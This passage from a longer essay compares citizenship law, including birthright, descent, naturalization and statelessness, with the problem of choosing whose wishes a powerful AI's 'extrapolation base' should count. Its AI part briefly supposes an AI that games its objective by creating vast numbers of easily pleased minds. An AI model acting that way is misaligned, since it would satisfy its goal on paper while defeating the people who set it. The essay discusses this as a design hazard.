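The classic statement of jus soli comes from Calvin's Case, which English judges decided in 1608. Robert Calvin was born in Scotland after its king, James VI, had also become king of England. He could not hold land in England if he was an alien there. The judges ruled that he was James's subject in both kingdoms. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) recounts, Sir Edward Coke explained the result as an exchange, beginning at birth, of the king's protection for the child's allegiance.

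The exceptions followed from that reasoning. The king could not protect people born in Normandy, which he claimed but didn't rule, or in a castle that enemies had captured, so those people were not his subjects. Ambassadors' children were not his subjects either, because the law treated ambassadors as if they had never left home. Everyone else born in the realm qualified, even if the mother left the next day. The rule covered the children of Roma parents too, although English law at the time required Roma to leave the country or face imprisonment or death.

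American courts applied much the same rule after independence, though the justices in *Barbara* disagree about how settled it was. The Supreme Court broke with it in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), ruling against an enslaved man suing for his freedom. Chief Justice Roger Taney accepted that Black Americans were born in the country and owed allegiance to its government, which was all that Coke's rule required. But he held that no descendant of slaves could be a citizen of the United States, so the exclusion would pass from parent to child permanently.

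After the Civil War, Congress reversed *Dred Scott*, first in the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and then in the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868. The amendment gives citizenship to people "born or naturalized in the United States, and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". Nearly all later litigation over this phrase has been about its last five words.

John Elk was born into a Native American tribe but left it and settled in Omaha, Nebraska, where an official refused to register him to vote. In *Elk v. Wilkins* (1884), the Supreme Court held that he was not a citizen because at birth he had owed allegiance to his tribe, which American law treated as a dependent nation with its own government. He could not become a citizen just by moving away. In 1924, Congress granted citizenship to all Native Americans born in the United States.

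Wong Kim Ark was born in San Francisco to Chinese parents, whom the law barred from naturalization because of their race. When he came back from a visit to China in 1895, officials refused to let him in. In 1898, the Supreme Court ruled that he was a citizen. Justice Horace Gray, who had also written *Elk*, read the amendment as restating the English rule and listed four exceptions: children of foreign rulers or diplomats, children born on foreign public ships such as warships, children of enemies occupying American territory, and children of tribal members. Gray also mentioned several times that Wong's parents had made their permanent home in the United States, but did not make clear whether the result depended on that.

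### Trump v. Barbara

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop recognising some children born in the United States as citizens. According to *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, the order covers children whose father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident and whose mother was in the country either unlawfully or lawfully but temporarily. Justice Samuel Alito cites an estimate that about 9% of American births in 2023 were to mothers in one of those situations, but some of the fathers were citizens or lawful permanent residents, so the order would not have covered their children.

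Several parents sued, and a federal judge in New Hampshire blocked the order for all the children it would affect. On 30 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision. Six of the nine justices thought the order unlawful, but only five thought it violated the Constitution.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the five, read "jurisdiction" in its ordinary sense of the power to govern. A tourist who commits a theft in Chicago can go to prison there, so she is subject to American jurisdiction, whereas a diplomat with immunity is not. Roberts noted that words the order relied on, such as "mother", "father", "lawful" and "temporary", don't appear in the clause. Children born in the United States to tourists or to people in the country unlawfully are therefore citizens at birth.

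Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful, but only because it conflicted with a statute. Congress had copied the amendment's wording into federal law in 1940 and again in 1952, after *Wong Kim Ark* had established what the words meant. Kavanaugh presumed that Congress had adopted that meaning, including the four exceptions. In his view, Congress could add new exceptions.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the phrase refers to domicile, a person's permanent legal home. Children take their parents' domicile, so a visitor's baby belongs to the country the visitor will return to. Thomas wrote that early Americans saw citizens as people who had made their home in a place and would fight for it. He also cited officials in the 1880s who refused to recognise as citizens children born in the United States to parents domiciled abroad.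 Roberts replied that immigrants can make a home in a country for years without becoming its citizens. He added that domicile came up in only one speech during Congress's debates on the clause, which would be odd if everyone's citizenship were to depend on it.

A domicile test would not clearly exclude everyone the order did. In a separate dissent, Gorsuch doubted whether it would exclude children whose parents had lived unlawfully in the United States for many years. The law assumes that everyone has a domicile somewhere, and it is hard to see where these parents' domicile could be if not in the United States.

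Alito would have required sole allegiance. The 1866 Act covered people born in the country and "not subject to any foreign power", and he argued that the same Congress must have meant the same thing when it approved the amendment a few months later. A baby born in Texas to Mexican parents can be a Mexican national from birth, with duties that include military training, and so on this reading is subject to a foreign power. Alito quoted Senator Lyman Trumbull, the author of the 1866 citizenship provision, who told the Senate that the amendment's phrase meant "Not owing allegiance to anybody else." But Roberts could quote Trumbull too, because he had also said that under the 1866 bill even a foreigner's infant born in the country was a citizen.

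None of these readings fits the precedents perfectly. If jurisdiction is just the power to govern, *Elk* is hard to explain, because Congress governed the tribes when it chose to and by 1817 had extended federal criminal law to many offences on their land. Roberts answered that the United States had voluntarily given up part of its authority over the tribes, as it does with diplomats. Sole allegiance explains *Elk* but not *Wong Kim Ark*, since Wong's parents were subjects of the emperor of China. Alito accounted for that case by treating people who had done all they could to become American as no longer subject to a foreign state, but nothing in the 1866 wording provides for this. Domicile fits the results of both cases but would be hard to apply, because officials would have to judge the intentions of a newborn's parents under a clause that doesn't mention parents.

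The justices also disagreed about whether the exceptions could be extended. Roberts treated them as few and fixed. Kavanaugh saw them as examples of a principle excluding children whose parents were not American citizens and belonged to another nation. He thought courts could extend this principle to circumstances the drafters of 1868 hadn't foreseen, such as large-scale illegal immigration. Roberts pointed out that the same principle would exclude Wong Kim Ark, whose case Kavanaugh thought was correctly decided.

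The same question would arise for an extrapolation base. If its definition excluded a few groups without saying whether the list was complete, an AI might infer a principle from those exclusions and exclude many people the designers meant to include. Stating that there are no other exceptions would prevent this, but the AI could not then exclude a new kind of case that resembled the old ones.

After the ruling, Trump asked Congress to end birthright citizenship by statute. Farley (2026), in *Trump's Dubious Claim that Birthright Citizenship Could Still Be Overturned with Legislation*, reports that experts in constitutional and immigration law dispute that Congress can do so. Under the majority's reasoning, it can't. According to the Congressional Research Service, a constitutional amendment would need two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. The drafters of the clause wanted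 to settle the matter permanently, but 158 years later four justices rejected the majority's reading of it, so replacing one member of the majority could change the outcome.

### Descent without a limit

Until 2025, the child of an Italian father or mother was Italian from birth, and so were that child's children, however long ago the family had left Italy. If a man emigrated to Argentina in 1890, and he and each of his descendants had three children, he would have 81 great-great-grandchildren. All 81 could be Italian, provided nobody in the line had lost Italian citizenship before having the next child. The Italian government estimated that 60 to 80 million people worldwide might qualify, which is more than the population of Italy.

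Several Italian courts thought this went too far and asked the country's Constitutional Court to impose a limit. The court refused in judgment 142 of 2025. *Iure sanguinis e discrezionalità legislativa*, an Italian commentary on the decision, explains that the court considered the choice of a limit a matter for the legislature.

By then the government had already changed the law through an emergency decree in March 2025, which parliament confirmed in May. According to Italy's Constitutional Court (Corte costituzionale, 2026), the new law treats someone who was born abroad and has another citizenship as never having acquired Italian citizenship, with three main exceptions. The old rule still applies to people who applied by 11:59 pm on 27 March 2025. People also qualify if a parent or grandparent has only Italian citizenship, or had only Italian citizenship at death. The third exception covers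 people with a parent who lived in Italy for at least two continuous years after becoming a citizen and before the child's birth.

The law applies to people born before it was passed. A brother and sister among the great-great-grandchildren in Buenos Aires could therefore have different nationalities if he applied on 26 March and she applied on 28 March.

A court in Turin argued that the law took away a citizenship that people like the sister already had. The Constitutional Court disagreed in judgment 63 of April 2026, holding that the law prevented her from ever acquiring citizenship rather than revoking it, and that a people is a community with real ties among its members. The law also did not affect anyone whose citizenship officials had already recognised. The Constitutional Court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the old rule, under which citizenship passed at birth and officials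 only confirmed it afterwards. Under that rule, the sister had been Italian all her life and just hadn't done the paperwork. *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis e diritto dell'Unione* criticises the reform's retroactive effect and the lack of any individual examination of the people affected.

Italian citizens are automatically EU citizens, so the law also affects who holds EU citizenship. In July 2026, in cases from Mantua and Campobasso, the Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling (Corte costituzionale, *Rinvio pregiudiziale interpretativo alla Corte di giustizia*, 2026). Scotti notes in *Cittadinanza iure sanguinis* (2026) that the judges did this less than three months after their April decision, while standing by their own view of the merits.

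Canada changed its rule in the opposite direction the same year. Since 2009, Canadian citizenship by descent had been limited to the first generation born abroad. If a Canadian born in Toronto had a daughter in Hong Kong, the daughter was Canadian, but a child she had outside Canada was not, even if the daughter had grown up in Toronto. In December 2023, an Ontario judge struck down this limit, partly because it gave Canadians born abroad a lesser form of citizenship.

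Parliament replaced the limit with a residence test, which took effect on 15 December 2025. A Canadian born abroad can now pass citizenship to a child born abroad if the parent spent at least 1,095 days (three years) in Canada before the birth. The days need not be consecutive. People born before the change whom the old limit had excluded generally became citizens without passing the test.

The 2009 limit counted generations, which is easy to do but gives only a rough guide to how attached a family is to the country. The residence test measures attachment more directly but requires more evidence, such as old school records, leases and passport stamps. It also lets a family living abroad pass down Canadian citizenship indefinitely, as long as someone in each generation spends three years in Canada before having children.

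### Ireland's retreat from unconditional jus soli

Citizenship by place of birth can also go to people with little other connection to the country. After the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the Irish constitution gave everyone born on the island of Ireland, including Northern Ireland, the right to be part of the Irish nation. In 2000, Man Lavette Chen, a Chinese citizen living in Britain, travelled to Belfast to give birth so that her daughter Catherine would be Irish. Irish citizenship made Catherine an EU citizen, and in October 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she could live in Britain and that her mother could stay to look after her.

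Irish voters had changed the rule by then. In a June 2004 referendum, 79% approved an amendment that let parliament set conditions. Since January 2005, a child of two foreign parents has generally been Irish at birth only if one of them had lived lawfully on the island for three of the previous four years. Some children are exempt, including those of British citizens.

Other countries had made similar changes. Britain ended unconditional jus soli with a 1981 act, and Australia and New Zealand now also consider the parents' status. *U.S.-style birthright citizenship is uncommon around the world* (DeSilver, 2026) covers 191 countries. In 33 of them, mostly in the Americas, nearly everyone born in the country still becomes a citizen automatically. In another 156, newborns automatically become citizens only if a parent is a citizen.

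Many countries have rules in between. In 26, including France and Spain, a child born there can qualify if a parent was also born there. In 17, foreign parents must be living in the country legally. A country may have different rules for different groups, so these figures overlap and don't add up to 191. DeSilver left Bangladesh and Tanzania out of the 33 because both require a citizen parent in practice, although their written laws appear to give citizenship to everyone born there.

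### Five children

An imaginary country, Norland, shows how much the results can differ. Its officials have to decide whether each of five newborns is a citizen. They could use jus soli with the usual exception for diplomats' children, descent with no limit, or descent that stops after the first generation born abroad.

| Child | Place of birth | Descent, no limit | Descent, first generation abroad only |
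|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Norland to two foreign diplomats | No | No | No |
| Born in Norland to two foreign tourists | Yes | No | No |
| Born abroad; a grandparent emigrated from Norland, and the parent was also born abroad | No | Yes | No |
| Born abroad to a foreign surrogate mother, for a couple from Norland | No | Depends on who the legal parents are | Depends on who the legal parents are |
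| Born abroad to two citizens who were born in Norland | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the tourists' child qualifies by place of birth. That child and the diplomats' child are the only two of the five who don't qualify under any version of descent.

Even for diplomats' children, who look like the easiest case, officials have to decide who is a diplomat. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to Russian spies living as Canadians. After the FBI arrested his parents in 2010, Canadian officials cancelled his citizenship under an exception for the children of a foreign government's representatives or employees. In 2019, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a decision to restore it. The judges explained that the exception applied only to children of people with diplomatic immunity, which Vavilov's parents did not have. A country can prosecute spies who lack immunity, so the case fits Roberts's reading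 of jurisdiction well.

The emigrant's grandchild would have a better chance of citizenship under the new Italian and Canadian laws than under Norland's limited rule. In Italy, the grandchild would qualify if the grandparent had never taken another nationality. In Canada, the parent would need to have spent three years in the country.

When a child is born to a surrogate, citizenship by descent depends on whether the law treats the woman who gives birth, the people who supply the egg and sperm, or the couple who intend to raise the child as the parents. In 2016, a surrogate in Canada gave birth to twin boys for a married couple, Andrew Dvash-Banks, an American, and Elad Dvash-Banks, an Israeli. One twin was conceived with Andrew's sperm and the other with Elad's. American officials recognised only Andrew's genetic son as a citizen. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that the other twin was a citizen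 too, because the couple were married when he was born. Canada didn't have to decide who the parents were, because both boys were citizens by birth in Ontario. If the country of birth grants citizenship only by descent, and it disagrees with the intended parents' country about who the parents are, a surrogate-born child can end up with no nationality.

If Norland relied entirely on place of birth, it would deny citizenship to a child born abroad to two of its own citizens. The Fourteenth Amendment has the same gap, so American parents overseas rely on statutes passed by Congress. Congress could change those statutes on its own, but it can't change the amendment that way.

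### How long mistakes last

Critics of jus soli focus on people with weak ties to the country. Alito imagines a child whose mother came to the United States only to give birth, and who then grows up in a hostile country, learning to hate America. That person could travel on an American passport and, under current precedent, would remain a citizen even after plotting against the United States. But unlimited citizenship by descent also includes people with weak ties, and in larger numbers, because an emigrant's great-great-grandchildren may never have visited the country or learned its language.

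Jus soli also leaves out people with strong ties to the country. A girl whose parents bring her to the United States unlawfully at six months old may grow up there and remember no other country. She still isn't a citizen, though her brother is because he was born after the family arrived.

Even so, a mistake under jus soli mostly affects one person. If the girl has children in the United States, they will be citizens whatever her own status. If the tourists' child goes home and raises a family there, his children don't inherit his citizenship under a pure place-of-birth rule. Under a descent rule, mistakes pass to later generations, as they did with the Dawes Rolls and in Italy. Under an act of 1912, Italian women usually could not pass on their citizenship, and officials went on applying that restriction to births before 1948. A man in São Paulo could therefore fail to qualify in 2020, unless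 he went to court, because his Italian grandparent in 1935 was his grandmother and not his grandfather.

Chinese immigrants could not naturalize. In his account of *Wong Kim Ark*, Alito writes that if their children had taken only their parents' status, the result would have been a population "permanently caught in limbo". Citizenship by place of birth ended the exclusion after one generation without requiring the repeal of the racist law that had caused it.

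This protection depends on the exceptions staying narrow. In 2013, the Dominican Republic's constitutional court removed it for many families by interpreting an exception for people "in transit" to cover migrants who had settled there over decades.

### Minds that people copy or make

For an extrapolation base that covers the whole world, birthplace and descent rules would almost always agree about human babies, because they are born on Earth to human parents. The rules would differ only if the starting population had gaps. If a designer's list missed an uncontacted tribe, a rule that admitted every human born on Earth would still include the tribe's later children, but a descent rule would not.

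No court or legislature has applied either rule to a digital mind, so the consequences of doing so can only be inferred. A place-of-birth rule would require deciding where a program was created, which is unclear if it ran in data centres in three countries from the start. The program's owner could also choose the location, much as Chen chose Belfast. If the rule covered the whole Earth, location would stop mattering, and every new digital mind would become a member as soon as it started running.

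Descent would create a different problem if any digital mind were already a member. A copy has an obvious parent, the original, so each copy would be a member too. If one member and all its copies duplicated themselves in each of 33 rounds, there would be 2³³ of them, or about 8.6 billion, more than the number of living humans. Copying could take minutes, whereas the emigrant from Genoa needed about a century to produce 81 great-great-grandchildren.

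A limit like Canada's old one would not solve this, because it restricts how many generations can inherit membership but not how many children each member has. Lawmakers could ignore that gap because no human parent has a billion children, but one original could make a billion direct copies. A residence test would slow copying down but would not reduce the final number of copies. The test would have to use calendar time, since a fast-running mind might experience three years in a week.

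A better approach, borrowed from inheritance law, is to divide a fixed amount, as Margaret's grandchildren did with her £120,000. If copies split their original's share, nobody could gain influence by making more of them. This would be harsh on copies that had lived apart for decades and developed their own wishes, so a designer might let them earn separate shares over time.

A mind that developers train from scratch has no obvious parent. The candidates include the company that trained it, the individual engineers, and the millions of people whose writing went into the training data. The dispute over the Dvash-Banks twins involved far fewer candidates and still took years to litigate. If membership passed from makers to the minds they made, whoever owned the most computers could add the most members. A designer could avoid that by requiring a later decision to admit new minds, instead of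 making them members at birth.

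## Naturalization and later admission

Naturalization makes a foreigner a citizen by a decision made after birth. The foreigner usually has to apply, meet a list of conditions, and persuade whoever makes the decision.

Malta's ordinary conditions for naturalization are fairly typical. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Malta* (2025), an applicant must have lived in Malta throughout the past year and for at least four of the six years before that. They must also know Maltese or English, be of good character, and satisfy the minister that they would be "a suitable citizen of Malta". The United States requires most applicants to have been lawful permanent residents for five years, know basic English, pass a civics test, show good moral character and take an oath of allegiance.

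An official can check how long an applicant has lived in the country and test their language. Whether the applicant is "suitable" is a matter of opinion, so the outcome depends largely on who decides and who can overrule them.

### Who decides, and what an applicant can appeal

In the United States, an immigration officer decides whether to naturalize an applicant. A rejected applicant can ask for a hearing before another officer and then go to a federal judge, who considers the whole application afresh. Irish applicants are in a weaker position because the minister has "absolute discretion". But in *Mallak v Minister for Justice* (2012), Ireland's Supreme Court held that the minister must normally give reasons despite that discretion. The minister had refused a Syrian refugee without explanation. Without reasons, an applicant can't tell whether the refusal was lawful or what to put right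 before trying again.

Some Swiss towns used to decide citizenship applications by secret ballot, after sending residents a leaflet describing each applicant. In March 2000, voters in Emmen, near Lucerne, accepted eight people from Italy and rejected all the other applicants, most of whom came from the former Yugoslavia. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ended these ballots in 2003, holding that a refusal must come with reasons, which a secret ballot can't provide.

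In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), the political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found that applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from richer European countries. Country of origin affected the result more than language skills or job prospects did. In a 2019 paper, they found that naturalization rates rose by about 60% once elected politicians took over the decisions from voters. The politicians came from the same towns as the voters, but they had to justify each rejection, and the applicant could challenge it in court.

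### Malta's investor scheme

Malta created a separate route for investors in 2013 and replaced it with a revised scheme in 2020. Under the 2020 scheme, an applicant paid the government €600,000 or €750,000, bought a home worth at least €700,000 or rented one for at least €16,000 a year, and gave €10,000 to a charity or similar body. Paying the larger sum cut the required period of legal residence from three years to one. Applicants could be legal residents without living in Malta, since they had to be there in person only twice, to give biometric data and later to take the oath.

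Every Maltese citizen is also an EU citizen and may live in any of the other 26 member countries, and authorised agents advertised the scheme on that basis. The European Commission took Malta to court, arguing that a country may grant nationality only to people who have a "genuine link" with it. The phrase comes from a 1955 decision of the International Court of Justice about Friedrich Nottebohm, a German businessman who had lived in Guatemala for more than 30 years. In October 1939 he became a citizen of Liechtenstein, which took his fees and waived its residence requirement. Guatemala later seized his property, treating him as an enemy national. The judges held that Liechtenstein could not bring a claim against Guatemala on his behalf because his ties to Liechtenstein were so slight.

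Malta replied that EU countries had kept control over nationality when they signed the treaties, that its minister could refuse any investor, and that the Commission had never said how much of a link would be enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-181/23* (2024) reports that the court's adviser, Advocate General Anthony Collins, agreed that EU law neither defines nor requires a genuine link. He thought that countries' duty to recognise one another's citizens did not oblige them to put any particular rule in their nationality laws.

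The judges ruled against Malta in April 2025 without relying on the genuine link. They held that nationality rests on a "special relationship of solidarity and good faith" between a state and its citizens, and that a state betrays the other members' trust if it grants nationality essentially in return for fixed payments. Malta's background checks didn't change the ruling, because officials used them to screen for risky applicants rather than for ties to the country. The residence condition didn't change it either, because an investor could shorten it by two years by paying €150,000.

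Van den Brink criticizes the ruling in *Why bother with legal reasoning?*. He points out that earlier judgments mentioned this relationship only to explain why states *may* protect it, for instance by reserving some rights for their own nationals. If states must now require solidarity, he argues, Italy's old rule of unlimited descent should also be unlawful, and so should the Spanish and Portuguese laws that offered citizenship to descendants of Jews expelled five centuries ago. Luke Dimitrios Spieker defends the ruling in Verfassungsblog's *It's solidarity, stupid!* (2025). He thinks the judges applied the genuine link "in disguise" and left each country free to find it in residence, family ties or public achievements.

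Van den Brink is right that the reasoning extends well beyond Malta. The judges decided that a payment is not a tie but never defined what counts as one, probably because recognising a payment is much easier than measuring a relationship. The Government of Malta (2025) said on the day of the ruling that it would bring its rules into line, and parliament abolished the investor route that July.

The rule against selling membership would suit an extrapolation base. Malta's sales of citizenship also gave buyers access to 26 other countries, and if members of a base had equal shares, each new member would reduce everyone else's influence. The other members could reasonably object if one company or government were selling places. A requirement of real ties is less useful, because a sufficiently powerful AI would affect everyone, and if being affected counts as a tie, the requirement would exclude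 nobody.

### Ozawa and Thind

For most of American history, an applicant's race determined whether they could naturalize. In 1790, Congress limited naturalization to any "free white person". In 1870, it added people of African birth or descent, so everyone else had to prove they were white. Congress had not defined "white", so judges had to define it.

In *White by Law* (1996), the legal scholar Ian Haney López counts 52 reported cases between 1878 and 1952. In all but one, the applicant claimed to be white. Judges rejected applicants from China, Japan, Burma, Hawaii and the Philippines, and all applicants of mixed race. They accepted Mexicans and Armenians, and disagreed about Syrians, Indians and Arabs. One Syrian, George Dow, lost twice before the same South Carolina judge in 1914 and won on appeal the next year.

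Haney López sorts the judges' reasons into four kinds: common knowledge, scientific evidence, the intentions of Congress, and precedent. In the early cases, science and common knowledge supported the same conclusion, and judges could cite both. The two conflicted over applicants from western and southern Asia, because anthropologists classed many of them as Caucasian but most white Americans did not think of them as white. From 1909 until the Supreme Court intervened, seven lower courts relied on science, six relied on common knowledge, and none relied on both.

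Takao Ozawa was born in Japan and had lived in the United States for 20 years when he applied for citizenship in Hawaii in 1914. He had gone to high school in Berkeley and spent nearly three years at the University of California. His family spoke English at home and went to American churches, and the government conceded that his character and education qualified him. He argued, among other things, that many Japanese people were as pale as Europeans whom judges accepted as white.

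The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Ozawa in November 1922. Justice George Sutherland rejected skin colour as a test because it varies so much within every race. He held that "white person" meant a member of "what is popularly known as the Caucasian race", and that Ozawa was clearly not one.

Three months later the justices decided the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, a Sikh from Punjab who had served in the American army during the First World War. A judge in Oregon had made him a citizen in 1920, and the government wanted the decision reversed. Thind seemed likely to win, because the Supreme Court had just said that white meant Caucasian, and leading anthropologists classed the people of northern India as Caucasian. His lawyers also claimed that he counted as white because the caste system had kept his ancestry pure.

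Sutherland, again writing for a unanimous court, ruled in February 1923 that Thind was not white. He wrote that the statute used words of ordinary speech, which judges should read according to "the understanding of the common man". In his view, "Caucasian" meant the same as "white" only in its popular sense. He noted that scientists disagreed on the number of races, and that some counted Polynesians and dark-skinned Africans as Caucasian, which would astonish the average white American.

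Haney López concludes that judges used science while it supported popular beliefs about race and dropped it when it stopped doing so. Sutherland had a respectable argument about interpretation, since the legislators of 1790 had written "white" and not "Caucasian". But he departed from the usage of 1790 himself when he accepted later immigrants from southern and eastern Europe as white, reasoning that Americans had received them as kin.

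Officials then used the decision to cancel the citizenship of other Indian Americans. A 1935 law for veterans allowed Thind to become a citizen the following year. Congress opened naturalization to Chinese applicants in 1943 and to Indians and Filipinos in 1946, and it abolished the racial test in 1952.

### Words with a scientific and an everyday sense

"Human", the key word in most definitions of an extrapolation base, has both a scientific and an everyday meaning, as "white" did in 1922. To a geneticist, HeLa cells, grown from the tumour of a woman who died in 1951, are living human tissue, but nobody would call a dish of them a human being. A faithful computer simulation of a dead woman's brain would belong to no biological species, but her children might insist that it was their mother. Palaeontologists often call Neanderthals human, which would matter if anyone revived them.

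"Sentient" may be a worse term. Moret uses it for anything that can have good or bad experiences, which might include crayfish. But in everyday speech, and especially in science fiction, it often means intelligent and self-aware, which would exclude crayfish and probably most mammals.

A designer who leaves such a word undefined lets the AI choose between its senses, and the AI may switch from one case to the next, as Sutherland did. A scientific definition doesn't fully solve the problem, because scientists revise their categories, as they did when they abandoned "Caucasian" as a biological race. The everyday sense depends on whose speech counts. The "common man" whose understanding kept Thind out was a white American, so existing members were defining the word that controlled admission. It is probably safest to state which sense governs, fix it to a date, and attach a list of decided examples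 that includes the awkward ones.

### Admitting non-humans now or later

The same issue of insiders judging outsiders divides Yudkowsky and Moret. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today, for the reasons of peace, simplicity and decency already described, and let their extrapolated wishes determine whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees" in a later round. His case for waiting, combined with the version on Arbital, has four steps:

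1. The designers may be wrong about which non-humans deserve a say.
2. If they wrongly leave some out, humans who knew more and had thought longer would notice, and the AI would admit them.
3. If they wrongly let some in, the mistake may be permanent, because the new members' wishes would influence every later decision, including decisions about their own membership.
4. The designers should therefore risk the mistake that can be corrected.

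Yudkowsky reasons similarly about whether the AI should grant each person their own wish. Humanity acting together could later choose that arrangement, but people living under it could not go back to acting together, so he calls it "a one-way hatch".

Moret would include every being with a realistic chance of being sentient, under the name Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The argument runs:

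1. A powerful AI could harm any sentient being.
2. Beings outside the base have only as much protection as those inside choose to give them.
3. There is a real chance that humans would choose to give too little, even after reflection.
4. The harm could then be astronomical, exceeding all the suffering there has ever been on Earth.
5. If the potential victims had a share of their own, that outcome would be far less likely.

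The fourth step depends mainly on digital minds. They would take few resources to copy, and people might not realise that they were suffering. A civilisation might run huge numbers of them in simulations for research or entertainment, or the AI might accidentally create them as parts of its own software. Moret also worries that humans might spread wildlife to other planets, along with the hunger and predation that many wild animals suffer.

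### Would the insiders open the door?

Yudkowsky's second step conflicts directly with Moret's third. Baum's example of men voting on women's suffrage gives some support to each side. Men did eventually admit women, so a population can choose to include more people, but this can take a very long time. Swiss men voted about two to one against women's suffrage in federal elections in 1959 and did not accept it until 1971. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men still refused women a vote in cantonal affairs in 1990, when the Federal Supreme Court overruled them.

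An AI could work through decades of reflection much faster than Swiss men did, but Yudkowsky's proposal depends on that reflection being good enough, which he doesn't guarantee. He accepts as "a real possibility" that an extrapolated majority of 80% might vote to exclude the other 20%, so later rounds could shrink the base as well as widen it. He refuses to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the AI, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. At most he would appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project.

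Arbital's more fundamental reply is that if humans would not choose to protect animals even after ideal reflection, then protecting them "wasn't right" in the first place. This follows if "right" means what people would want on reflection, which is the theory of ethics behind Arbital's version of CEV. Someone who thinks that torturing a pig would be wrong whatever humans concluded has no reason to accept the reply. Moret's proposal doesn't depend on any theory of what makes things right, but its third step assumes that extrapolated humans could be mistaken about animals.

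Moret also disputes how Yudkowsky handles doubt. If a being might be able to suffer, leaving it out risks harming it, so on this view uncertainty about animals favours including them. Leaving them out also can't always be corrected later, since admitting chimpanzees in a later round would do nothing for those that had died in the meantime.

### Being outvoted

Yudkowsky's third step is strongest where numbers are large. There are an estimated 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every human, so if ants had equal shares, human wishes would hardly count. The philosopher Jeff Sebo has proposed giving a being that might be sentient a weight equal to the probability that it is, multiplied by how much it would matter if it were. Suppose ants have a 10% chance of being sentient and, if they are, an ant's interests matter a thousandth as much as a human's. Each ant would get one ten-thousandth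 of a human share, and ants together would still outweigh humans by about 250 to 1.

Baum finds it hard to justify excluding digital minds merely because they would win every vote, and compares doing so to the white minority's disenfranchisement of the black majority in South Africa. But he grants that including them could give them control of the whole process.

Arbital raises the concern that animals, once extrapolated, might want very strange things, such as to become emperors ruling over other suffering animals. Moret answers that predators' violent wishes would meet overwhelming opposition, because their potential victims would also be in the base and would want above all not to suffer. This answer is plausible for cruelty but less reassuring about the animals' other wishes, because an animal majority that never hurt anyone could still leave humans with very little influence.

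The extrapolation base also needs a rule for admitting new beings. If the AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could cheat by creating vast numbers of easily pleased minds. Moret would therefore have the AI act at each moment on the wishes of those who exist then, and add newcomers as they appear. Existing members would decide which new minds to create, knowing that each would get a share. This prevents the AI from choosing whose wishes count, but it may not stop a majority of members from creating allies to entrench themselves.

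Moret claims only that there are strong reasons for the wider base, and does not conclude that anyone should build the sentientist version, because its dangers might outweigh those reasons. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then misjudge whether they were suffering. A humans-only AI would be less likely to cause this accident. Pushing for the wider base could also provoke a backlash from people who want the narrower one, which could leave animals worse off.

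### Protection before membership

Neither side's argument requires that protection and the vote be granted together. States often protect people who can't vote. For example, a foreigner who can't vote in Ireland can still call the police there. But such protection is weak if members can easily withdraw it. In 1913, California barred immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship from owning farmland. The law was aimed at Japanese farmers, and the Supreme Court later confirmed in *Ozawa* that Japanese immigrants could not naturalize.

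A designer could therefore start with a humans-only base and add a fixed rule that the AI may not cause extreme suffering to any being with a realistic chance of sentience, whatever the base's members want. This would address most of Moret's fourth step without giving ants control of the future. Yudkowsky would object that the designers might get the rule wrong. They might, but one narrow rule leaves less room for error than a list of ten rights. Wrongly protecting a being that can't suffer would also do much less damage than wrongly giving a vote to it and billions of others of its kind.

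The later vote on membership would still need a procedure. Naturalization begins with an application, which a chimpanzee can't make, so the AI would have to raise the question for each kind of excluded being in every round. The Swiss results suggest that it should also have to give reasons for each refusal and let someone challenge them on the excluded beings' behalf.

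## Statelessness and loss of membership

Someone who is refused naturalization is normally still a citizen of the country they came from, but a stateless person is not a citizen of any country. The 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons defines a stateless person as someone "not considered as a national by any State under the operation of its law". UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, regards this definition as the treaty's most significant contribution to international law. Whether someone meets it depends on how officials apply the law as well as on the wording of the statute. A person who is a citizen on paper can therefore be stateless if the authorities consistently refuse to treat them as one.

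### How two sound rules can leave a child out

Suppose that Norland, the imaginary country used earlier, gives citizenship only by place of birth, and that its neighbour Westmark gives it only by descent. A Norland couple working in Westmark have a daughter there. She is stateless, because she was born outside Norland and her parents aren't citizens of Westmark. A son born in Norland to a Westmark couple would be a citizen of both countries.

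Neither rule is defective by itself. If every country used Norland's rule, every child born on a country's territory would have exactly one nationality. If every country used Westmark's, every child of a citizen would have at least one. The gap appears only because the two countries use different rules, so neither legislature would find it by studying only its own law.

Some nationality laws don't let women pass on citizenship on the same terms as men, and the Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *Global Overview* lists this sex discrimination as a cause of statelessness. In Lebanon, for example, a married woman generally can't give her children her nationality, so if her husband is stateless, her children usually are too.

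A single worldwide extrapolation base could not have a gap of the Norland kind. But if several projects each built an AI for its own population, someone could be left out of every population even if each project's membership rule was reasonable.

### The 1961 defaults

A second treaty, the *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* (reprinted by UNHCR), closes many of these gaps with default rules. Under Article 1, a state must give its nationality to anyone born on its territory who would otherwise be stateless. If Westmark had joined the treaty, it would have to give nationality to the Norland couple's daughter. If only Norland had joined, Article 4 would require Norland to do so, because her parents were its nationals. The treaty otherwise leaves each country's ordinary rules on nationality at birth unchanged.

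Article 1 is weaker than it first appears. A state may grant nationality automatically at birth or only on application, and it need not accept applications until the child turns 18. It may require up to five years' residence immediately before the application, or ten years in total, and may refuse people who have committed national security offences or been sentenced to five years or more in prison. A child could therefore be stateless until adulthood in a country that fully complies with the treaty.

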